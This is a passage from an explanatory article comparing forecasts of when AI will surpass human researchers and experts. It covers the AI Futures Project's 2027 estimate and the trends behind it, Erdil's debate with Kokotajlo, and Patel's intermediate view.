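The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now expects such change very soon. Lifland and colleagues at the group define a superhuman AI researcher as one good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. They think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

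They got there by extending several trends:

| What they extended | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| How much more productive staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |

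The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. METR's estimate for Anthropic was the largest influence on the new forecast, so if nostalgebraist's explanation is right, the case for 2027 is much weaker. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published in a hurry and that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecast's co-authors, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the difference isn't huge and that the world needs a plan either way (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by next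 year, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Patel, who hosted the debate, takes a position in between. He expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks it is naive to assume GPT-6 can take over all office work, because models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive (Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). A new employee who forgot each day's lessons overnight would have the same problem, and thinking faster wouldn't fix it.

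All three forecasts give dates earlier than Gawdat's 2049. But they are about when AI will match or outperform human experts, and none of them depends on a factor of a billion.
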